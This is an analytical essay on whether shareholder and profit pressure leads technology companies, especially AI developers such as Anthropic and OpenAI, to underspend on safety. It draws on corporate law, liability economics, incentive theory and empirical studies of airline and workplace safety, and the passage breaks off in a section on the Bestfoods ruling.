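# Profit pressure and internal safety advocates at technology companies: can shareholder pressure be balanced?

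## Who decides how much a technology company spends on safety?

In the United States, no statute sets how much money, staff time and computing power a technology company must devote to keeping its products from hurting people. Managers decide the amount, supervised by a board of directors that shareholders elect in most companies. Safety staff, the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm a company's products could do, tend to want more. Shareholder pressure, meaning pressure to raise profit or share value, tends to push the amount down. It reaches managers through votes, funding, share prices, takeovers and pay in shares.

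Shareholders have a selfish reason to pay for some safety, because a disaster that bankrupts the company wipes out their investment. They have much less reason to prevent external harm, which is damage to people outside the company that the company does not pay for. A counterweight is any rule, body or group that makes neglecting safety worse for managers or makes safety easier for them to fund.

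Artificial intelligence developers are now the most closely watched case. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq after selling $81.3 billion of shares, the largest initial public offering on record according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its founders set up the company to put safety ahead of commerce, and they now also answer to public investors.

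### What the money buys

Safety spending at an AI developer has four main parts. The company pays safety staff. It gives them computing power that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. After finishing a model, it gives testers days or weeks to try to make the model misbehave before release. And it sometimes delays or cancels a release because of what the testers found.

Salaries and chips appear in a budget, but testing time and delay mostly result in lost sales, which can be far larger. Anthropic's annualised revenue, the current pace of sales projected over twelve months, rose by $10 billion in October 2026 alone, to $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. If one new model had caused all of that growth, holding it back for a month would have cost Anthropic about $830 million in sales, a twelfth of $10 billion.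 A safety team of 200 people, at an assumed cost of $1 million each, would cost less than a quarter of that for a whole year. This example overstates the loss from delay, since no single release accounts for a month's growth and sales are not profit, but the loss could be much smaller and still exceed the team's annual cost.

A company also has to keep paying its bills while a release is delayed. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months, or close to $6 billion a month. Customers pay largely by use, but much of the infrastructure costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. Cancelling a release costs even more, because the company has already paid to train the model.

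OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter blamed much of the shortfall on the weak reception of one model, GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. Delaying a model could reduce revenue in a similar way, because customers would also go without the better product that the sales plan assumed.

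Anthropic may run short of time rather than money. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company acknowledged to investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. A bigger safety budget helps only partly with that, because some tests can't be sped up with more money.

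### The path of a release decision

Procedures differ between developers and change often, but a hypothetical case shows the usual order of events. Testers find that a new model can carry out a kind of cyberattack that the previous model could not. The filter meant to block such requests catches only most of them, so the testers ask for six more weeks to build a better one.

The people who decide first consult the company's safety framework, a published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. A framework can call for stronger safeguards, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular filter is strong enough. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes such judgements and cannot guarantee that it gets them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

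Even at this first step, testers may own shares, so asking for a delay may reduce their own wealth. Dagens PS's *5 oväntade detaljer bakom Anthropics rekordnotering* reports that Anthropic's employees had $119 billion in unrealised gains on their share options at the end of September. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees each held at least $1 million in vested shares, though nobody has verified that figure person by person.

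The request then goes to the managers who run research and products. They have a launch date that the sales team has mentioned to customers, and computing capacity set aside to serve the new model. Customers who pay by use can quickly shift work to a rival. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, give managers a reason to spend on safety because they do not want a supplier whose model causes an incident, but they are more likely to notice a missing feature than a missing test.

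If the managers and the testers disagree, the chief executive decides, and here most of the outside pressure arrives at once:

- **Competitors.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if the company sits out the race "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported. Amodei also described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which Anthropic's safety work makes harder to bear.
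- **Investors.** A company that still needs to raise money has to keep them interested. OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion; by December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors longer to join, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).
- **Lenders.** Debt comes with dates. Anthropic warned that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. OpenAI plans to borrow too, without yet having a rating from the main credit agencies, which may raise its interest costs.
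- **Cloud suppliers.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it and sell rival models. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from sales through their platforms, as Dagens PS reported. A supplier in that position need not mention safety at all. It can simply favour its own model on price or placement while the other company waits.

The last decision-maker is the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and can in principle halt a release. But it depends heavily on what executives choose to tell it, and many boards never vote on any product. Stop authority is the formal power to delay or block a release, a training run or an operation. The chief executive and the board have it in any company, while safety staff often have only a right to advise. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*,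 for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

Even a board with full legal power can have little practical power. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the episode to argue that the most dangerous pressure on AI developers comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold large equity stakes and whose departure could cripple the company. It acknowledges that its account of the participants' motives is speculation. The leverage itself is easier to establish, since Altman once told an interviewer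 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

If the testers lose the argument, information can still leave the chain of command through a whistleblower or a disclosure duty. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority, whether or not any employee complains. Securities law imposes one on companies that sell shares to the public, which is why Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October filing to risks, as KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) described. Because that duty exists to benefit investors, Anthropic framed even catastrophic dangers partly in terms of their possible effects on its business. It also warned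 that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash against all of them.

### What directors owe shareholders

US law does not oblige companies to maximise profit, though people often say it does. Such an obligation would make it legally risky for a board to accept the testers' six weeks, but US law gives boards much more discretion than that.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is the obligation to act with care and loyalty when managing other people's property. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors must put shareholders' interests above everyone else's when carrying out this duty. The economist Milton Friedman gave the view its best-known defence in a 1970 essay in *The New York Times Magazine*. He argued that an executive works for the owners and should make them as much money as possible within the law and ethical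 custom. He also argued that an executive who spends the owners' money on social causes is in effect taxing them without a vote.

Two court cases matter most to the legal question. In the first, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends because he wanted to expand his factories and cut the price of cars. He said openly that he wanted workers and buyers to share the benefits. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million and said that a business corporation exists primarily to profit its stockholders. In a less well-known part of the ruling, the court refused to stop the factory expansion, saying that judges are not business experts.

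*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) applied the principle in Delaware, whose law governs most large US companies. The two men who controlled Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's character as a community service. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the defence down, holding that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not pursue a policy that openly aims not to maximise the company's economic value for its stockholders.

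Ford and the Craigslist directors got into trouble because they more or less announced that shareholders came second. A director can justify safety spending in shareholders' interests by saying that a catastrophic accident would destroy the company, its customers' trust and its licence to operate. Courts then apply the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The rule easily protects a decision to spend six weeks on extra testing and, unfortunately, also a decision to skip it.

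Delaware law limits directors' discretion over safety in two ways. Once directors decide to sell control of a company for cash, courts expect them to seek the best price, and safety plans count for little. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the dangers central to their business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because they alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. This duty requires a monitoring system but does not set how much a company must spend on safety.

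If the law gives directors this much freedom, most of the pressure they feel must come from elsewhere. The obvious candidates are funding rounds, share prices, takeover bids and employees' stock options. Directors' beliefs also play a part. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts to AI, observe that boards tend to think they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, and act accordingly even when there is no threat of a takeover. A chief executive who tells safety staff that "the law requires" a launch is usually mistaken, or is using the law as an excuse for a commercial choice.

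Founders who want to remove the doubt can form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal structure protects directors who choose safety but does little to compel others to do so, because people harmed by the company gain no right to sue over how its directors balance these interests.

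The choice can still lower a company's share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's corporate form might lead some investors to value its shares at a discount. There was little sign of this on the first day, when the shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei promised the same day that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would not bend to business pressure. Corporate law does not prevent him from keeping that promise. But investors had not yet seen what it would cost them, so the opening price is little evidence of how they would react to a long delay.

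### Who controls the main AI developers

OpenAI has not yet gone public, though it confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September it ruled out listing that year and cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December it was aiming to list in the first half of 2027. Safety may well have been the reason in September, though the weak demand for its shares since then would have been a reason to wait anyway.

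Of the six developers below, only Microsoft has a board that ordinary shareholders could vote out. At the others, investors have to exert influence through share prices, funding and pay. Control at Anthropic is the hardest to summarise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

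| Developer | Who controls it, December 2026 | Publicly traded? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | No; filed in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | Through Alphabet |
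| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder; shareholders at large elect the board | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |

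## Why might a profit-seeking company spend too little on safety?

A company spends too little on safety whenever its managers weigh the cost of a precaution against the company's own losses and ignore losses to others. This can happen even if the managers are honest, well informed and under no legal duty to maximise profit.

### Adding up the same accident twice

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by Δp. If the accident would cost the company L_private, the precaution pays for itself when c is less than Δp × L_private. Society benefits when c is less than Δp × L_total, where L_total also includes harm to people outside the company. L_private is usually smaller than L_total, so some precautions that would benefit society would lose the company money.

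A hypothetical AI developer could delay a release at a cost of $2 billion in sales, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $500 billion of damage, of which the company could lose at most $100 billion. The delay would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion, so society should want it. But the company's own expected loss would fall by at most $1 billion, which is less than the sales it would give up, so it releases without delay.

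The same company would pay for a shorter delay costing, say, $800 million. Its choice would differ from the best one for society only when a precaution costs between $1 billion and $5 billion.

Testers can't measure the reduction in risk, Δp, this precisely, which makes the underspending worse. With these losses, a $2 billion delay pays off for society if it cuts the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points, but for the company only if the cut is more than 2 points. An honest estimate could easily fall anywhere between those thresholds, and managers who want to launch have a reason to believe the lower estimates.

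The developer chooses to delay once its own loss from the accident, L_private, exceeds $200 billion, since 1% of $200 billion is the $2 billion that the delay costs. It can therefore make the right choice without bearing the full $500 billion. Liability, insurance and reputation can all raise L_private, and together they must add a bit more than $100 billion.

Concern for its reputation could give a very valuable company much of the incentive it needs to spend on safety. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's valuation passed $2 trillion when its shares opened on 19 November. At that size, an accident that scared away enough customers to cut the company's value by a tenth would cost its shareholders $200 billion, before any legal costs. But customers and investors can only punish a company for an accident they can trace to it. The cost of a delay also grows with sales, so the loss from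 an accident isn't automatically larger relative to the cost of delay at a bigger company.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. A filing written for investors is bound to be mostly about L_private.

### Damage beyond what the company owns

The hypothetical developer would make the same decision even if a court could order it to pay all $500 billion, because its shareholders have limited liability. They can lose their investment but not their other property, so once the company is bankrupt, the remaining damages go unpaid.

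Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that people and companies can take too little care when they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Lawyers call them "judgment proof". A person with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might run it less carefully than it should. Large companies can also be judgment proof, for example if they sell a harmful drug or cause a large oil spill.

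Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Shavell's model predicts that under this rule, a company with assets below a certain level takes no care, and that above that level, care rises with assets. By that logic, a small start-up with a powerful AI model is more worrying than Google with the same model.

A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was less careful than the law requires, can give a stronger incentive. Suppose the invented developer's $100 billion consists entirely of court damages, and courts regard the delay as required care. By delaying, the developer avoids all liability instead of halving the chance of it. That saves 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion, which equals the cost of the delay, so the threshold falls from $200 billion to $100 billion.

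Economists disagree about how generally a negligence rule works better than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money rather than effort, as it does with a delay. A negligence rule also requires the court to know how long a careful developer would have tested.

Insurance could in principle close the gap completely. If the policy and the risk both last a year, a fair premium for $500 billion of cover would be $10 billion without the delay and $5 billion with it. If the insurer could check that the company had delayed, the company would save $5 billion in premiums by spending $2 billion on the delay.

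The company has little reason to buy the policy, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for damage it could otherwise leave to the victims. A government can make insurance compulsory, but if the insurer can't see how careful the company is, the premium won't depend on that care. The company also no longer risks even its own $100 billion, so it has less reason to take care than it had without insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise finds that the effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on whether insurers can observe that care. An insurer can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but it would have a much harder time judging whether six weeks of tests on an AI model were any good.

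Companies may be unable to buy insurance for the worst accidents. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

Shavell's other remedies also have drawbacks. A minimum-asset rule shuts out small companies that could have paid for the harm they cause on average. Safety regulation works directly, but its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the technology. Governments can also threaten managers with prison, or extend liability to others who control the company's conduct and have money of their own. For an AI developer, liability might extend to a parent company or a cloud supplier with a large shareholding, if it controlled the developer's conduct.

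### What a rival does to the sums

The $2 billion cost of the delay includes some sales that would go to a competitor and some that no company would make.

Suppose two identical companies, A and B, each face the decision above. If one delays alone, it loses $2 billion in sales, of which $1.5 billion goes to the other. If both delay, customers have nowhere to go and each company loses only $0.5 billion. Either way, a company that delays saves $1 billion in expected accident losses. Compared with both releasing now, each company's result in billions of dollars is:

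| | B releases now | B delays |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +1.5, B: −1 |
| **A delays** | A: −1, B: +1.5 | A: +0.5, B: +0.5 |

Company A earns more by releasing now whatever company B does, and the same is true of B. So both release now, although both would be richer if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if the releases harm no one outside the two companies, and any such harm makes the result worse for everyone else.

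A delay by one company may also reduce risk less than it seems to. If A's customers move to B and that raises B's accident risk from 2% to 3%, the increase cancels out A's reduction and the total risk hasn't changed. I expect this depends on which company is ahead, though. A single malicious user can do great damage, so a company whose model has a capability that no rival's model has reduces the danger for as long as it delays release. Delaying achieves very little if a rival already sells an equivalent model.

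Anthropic's stated position fits the table. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a commitment to bring in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but to slow development only if the whole industry does. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic also warned investors that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave dangers that its own precautions can't remove. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

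Competition can also make good behaviour cheaper, because a company in a crowded market has less profit to give up, as Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Suppose a factory can make 100 units at $6 each with a dirty process or $9 each with a clean one. If the units sell for $12, choosing the clean process costs the owners $300 in profit. If they sell for $7, the clean process would lose money, so an owner who refuses to use the dirty one shuts down and gives up only the $100 in profit it would have earned.

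That works if the owners don't mind closing the company. But Hart and Zingales note that managers and workers may care a great deal about its survival, and that shareholders might then vote for the dirty process to keep it going. They also consider a market with just two companies, where the clean one may lose everything to a dirty rival that does even more damage. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway. Frontier AI looks more like this two-company market than the crowded one. Developers expect large profits from leading it, and they would give those up by dropping out.

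### What staff earn by launching

When managers decide what to reward, they can count sales and check whether a launch happened on time, but they can't count the accidents that safety work prevented.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker has limited attention, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure. Factory workers paid by the piece may wear out the machines. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for any task that competes with it, and sometimes the best contract is a flat salary.

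By this argument, a large launch bonus will make an engineer at an AI developer skimp on testing, even if the engineer sincerely cares about both launching and testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is to give one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give another employee the rest, with steadier pay. That is a good economic case for separate safety staff.

Paying safety staff in shares undermines the split, because it rewards them for the company's commercial success. Imagine a tester with $2 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion. A delay that costs the company $2 billion takes $4,000 off the value of those shares, but adds back $2,000 by making a $100 billion accident less likely. The tester faces the same comparison as every other shareholder, and it leaves out the harm to people outside the company.

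Few people would drop a serious objection over $2,000, so I think the danger lies in the rarer disputes that put the company's whole valuation at risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Employees who demanded Altman's return may have admired him, but they also had a lot of money at stake. Stock options further encourage employees to favor risk, because holders share in every gain but lose nothing more once the share price falls below the price at which they can buy.

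A company could also use shares to reward safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers grants that deliver more shares after three years if the company meets safety goals and avoids accidents, but it identifies two problems. First, whoever measures safety would control everyone's pay, so the chapter suggests giving that job to an outside referee such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Second, some dangers may take decades to appear, and few employees would accept a job that made them wait that long for their pay.

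### When safety pays for itself

Safety and profit do not always conflict, since a company has good commercial reasons to prevent many kinds of harm. The argument for leaving safety to the market is stronger than its critics sometimes admit.

Customers pay for reliability when a failure would hurt them and they can tell a reliable product from an unreliable one. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records. AI developers also sell to a few very large buyers, who can afford to run their own tests. Five customers supplied 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Together they paid more than $8 billion of a total above $33 billion, so the company must listen if one of them complains. But the bank has no commercial reason to care whether the same model helps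 a stranger make a weapon. It might even resent a safeguard that blocks some of its own harmless requests.

Lawsuits give a company a financial reason to avoid harming strangers, as contracts do for customers, but only if the victims can find out who harmed them, prove it and collect damages. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. The threat of a lawsuit should work fairly well when a chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice. It works badly when an anonymous criminal uses three companies' models in an attack, and worst when a disaster costs more than the company owns.

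Safety can also help with recruitment. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that the company's mission helps it attract talented people, and warned that drifting from that mission under competitive pressure could damage the culture they credit for the company's success. Newmoney reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, so losing even a small group of key researchers could be expensive. This incentive holds as long as candidates care about safety, can see what the company actually does and have other places to work. It weakens if the people who care most leave and the company replaces them with people who don't mind a weaker commitment to safety.

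The cleverest version of the business case concerns investors who own shares in nearly every large company. An accident at one developer would hurt their other holdings, so they would bear some of the harm that the developer doesn't. They also lose nothing when a customer moves from A to B, since they own shares in both. In the example above, a joint delay would cost each developer $0.5 billion and save each $1 billion, so such an investor would want it even before counting any damage to banks, airlines or hospitals.

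Hart and Zingales mention a drawback of this kind of ownership, which is that managers who serve the same investors could also stop competing on price without making an illegal agreement. Such ownership encourages safety only if the harm falls on companies in the portfolio, and the deaths of people who own no shares barely affect the portfolio. The investors also need a way to make managers listen, which they lack at most AI developers because founders or a parent company hold the votes.

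### What shareholders want and what the market rewards

All of this assumes that shareholders want only money, which Hart and Zingales deny. People who own shares also buy electric cars and free-range chicken, and they might well accept a lower profit to avoid doing harm. Hart and Zingales therefore distinguish market value, what the shares would sell for, from shareholder welfare, which also includes the owners' ethical concerns.

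Friedman argued that companies should make money and let shareholders do good with it. Hart and Zingales agree when shareholders can do the same good as cheaply themselves, as with gifts to charity, but not when the same act produces both the profit and the harm. For example, they argue that Walmart may prevent more deaths by not selling high-capacity gun magazines than its shareholders would by giving the profit to a gun-control campaign. AI releases often look like that case, because shareholders can't use their dividends to undo a cyberattack already carried out with a model's help.

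In their model, each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on harm to other people. The shareholder votes for the cleaner option if λ is greater than the profit given up divided by the harm avoided. For the invented AI developer, the delay costs a net $1 billion and avoids $4 billion of expected harm to others, which is 1% of the $400 billion they would bear. Any shareholder willing to give up more than 25 cents of their own money to prevent a dollar of harm to others would vote to wait.

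Hart and Zingales blame the competition for control for the fact that companies owned by such people behave as if nobody cared. Suppose a company could earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. The clean option is better for society, because the other is worth only $90 after the damage. Now a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares for $120 and announces that, after winning a majority, it will force any remaining shareholders to sell at a lower price, equivalent to $110 for the whole company.

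A small shareholder who hates pollution will still sell to a bidder who plans to pollute. Selling brings $120 instead of $110 if the bid succeeds, and if it fails, the shareholder can use the $120 to buy back in at $100. One person's shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so the shareholder has little reason to feel guilty. The bidder wins, switches to the dirty process and makes $30. Directors who expect such a bid may choose the dirty process first to keep their jobs.

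The reverse takeover doesn't happen, because a well-meaning bidder would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 after the clean-up. Hart and Zingales call this one-way movement "amoral drift".

They acknowledge that this no longer happens in its pure form. Delaware's courts have made it hard for a bidder to threaten shareholders who refuse to sell with a much lower price, and most boards can adopt a poison pill, a defence that in practice forces the bidder to win a vote. They think the remaining pressure comes mainly from a mistaken idea of directors' legal duty, which directors and fund managers share.

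Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on such questions. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* adds that a vote also deals with Friedman's fear that managers will indulge their own causes at the owners' expense. The proposal depends on the assumption that people behave better when they feel responsible for a decision. Hart and Zingales cite some evidence for this, including an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households didn't answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call. People who would feel obliged to give apparently preferred not to be asked. This gives the theory some support, but deciding whether to answer the door is very different from voting on a $2 billion delay.

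### Amoral drift without takeovers

A hostile takeover is close to impossible at the leading AI developers, so if amoral drift occurs there, it must have another cause. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds one in how these companies pay for top researchers and huge amounts of computing power. A young company doesn't have enough cash for these, and banks won't lend to it, so it pays with shares. The shares let researchers and cloud suppliers profit from risk, whereas as ordinary employees and creditors they would have preferred a stable company.

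On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people, because they limited ordinary investors' power but gave the same financial motive to groups with far more leverage.

The chapter also suggests ways to raise money without creating such groups. A company could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Giving up on those goals would then cost existing shareholders money. But developers need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would be hard to raise that much from lenders willing to accept a poor return for a good cause.

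I find the mechanism convincing but the evidence thin, because it comes mostly from one week at OpenAI. The directors never showed that they had dismissed Altman to prevent a particular danger. The episode shows that staff and suppliers can defeat a board, but not that they made any product less safe. Employees can also use the same leverage to protect safety, by threatening to leave if the company drops its commitments, and the chapter gives that possibility little weight.

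### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some people go further and conclude that any developer that gives up profit for safety will fall behind, leaving only profit-maximisers to build the most advanced models.

Taken literally, the claim is already doubtful, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both leading AI companies despite their legal structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI.

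But a company with a noble purpose in its charter can still make every release decision exactly as a profit-maximiser would, in which case its success is no evidence either way about whether companies can afford restraint. A proper test would track, over several years, how developers fared after accepting large, visible costs for safety. It would have to include those that failed, because a sample of today's leaders leaves out any company that was too cautious to become one.

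There is much better support for the weaker claim that a developer must attract enough money to buy computing power on the scale of its rivals'. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its founders added for-profit parts because they concluded that they couldn't compete without far more capital. To raise that money, a company has to appeal to investors, but it doesn't have to maximize its profit.

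How much delay the company can afford depends on its finances. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still has most of the $141 billion it has raised, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. A delay that cost $2 billion would use about 1.5% of its cash. Even with its enormous computing bills, the company could survive several such delays.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic could keep its place. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, with each generation of models helping to build the next. If that claim is correct, a lead could compound quickly, and a six-week delay might hurt the company far more than the lost sales would.

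## Does financial pressure make companies less safe?

Financial pressure seems to make companies less safe, at least in industries that have counted accidents for decades. Most estimated effects are modest, with accidents, injuries or pollution rising by 5% to 12%, and some studies suggest the opposite.

The research covers three kinds of pressure that are easy to confuse. A company may lack the cash to pay for precautions it would otherwise take. It may have enough cash but be about to miss a quarterly earnings forecast. Or it may have an owner who pushes managers hard for profit. These pressures call for different remedies. A loan helps a company that has run out of money, for example, but does nothing about an owner who wants higher returns.

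### Shortage of cash

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) from the previous year, because an accident costs money and would lower the margin in the year it happened.

After adjusting for flight length, experience, routes and calendar year, Rose found that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. That difference in margin is one standard deviation, a measure of how much margins typically vary. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, it meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. In one version of her model, accident rates at all airlines fell by about 7% a year for other reasons, so a typical difference in margin mattered about as much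 as one year of industry-wide improvement.

Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, so the two could be linked even if profit had no effect on safety. To test this, Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The link became stronger, so lasting differences in management can't explain it.

The main weakness is that accidents are rare. The average airline in the sample had 1.3 a year and a fatal one about every six years. The link looked strongest at smaller airlines and disappeared at the largest, but the estimates were too imprecise to prove that the groups differed. Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious harm and happen far more often. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents,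 though she couldn't tell whether those airlines had more incidents or only reported more of them.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied 43,721 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. Comparing each workplace with itself over time, they found 5.6% more injuries in the year after a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets. Injuries did not predict later debt, which suggests that injuries weren't causing the borrowing. But the link between injuries and cash disappeared in the same comparison, which doesn't fit well with the theory that financial pressure makes companies less safe.

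Cohn and Wardlaw then turned to three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States temporarily cut its tax on profits brought home from abroad from 35% to 5.25%, which gave some companies a windfall.
- The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 squeezed companies whose debts happened to fall due at the time.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

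In each case, injuries fell when cash rose, relative to similar workplaces that were unaffected. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%, but that increase is huge, equal to almost 15% of a company's assets. The tax windfall was a little over a quarter of that size, so the associated fall in injuries was only about 2.4%.

The three tests also vary in quality. In the credit crisis test, injury trends already differed between the two groups of workplaces before the crisis. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. The tax test was the cleanest, but when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, one of their two models no longer gave a statistically significant result.

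Lenders can also pressure companies directly. Most large loans come with covenants, conditions the borrower must keep, and breaking one gives the lender a say over spending. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after such breaches and attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders demand. But a company that breaks a covenant is usually in trouble already, so it is hard to separate the lender's influence from the effects of that trouble.

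The evidence on debt isn't unanimous. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer violations of federal workplace-safety rules. That study had a small sample and counted violations that inspectors found, but a company can cut back on training or maintenance without breaking a rule.

### When a parent company can walk away

Shavell's theory predicts that a company has less reason to prevent harm if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. The 1998 US Supreme Court ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it possible to test this. The ruling made it harder for the government to charge a parent company for cleaning up toxic waste left by an insolvent subsidiary. Before then, courts in some regions had held parent companies responsible quite broadly, while others already applied a narrow rule.

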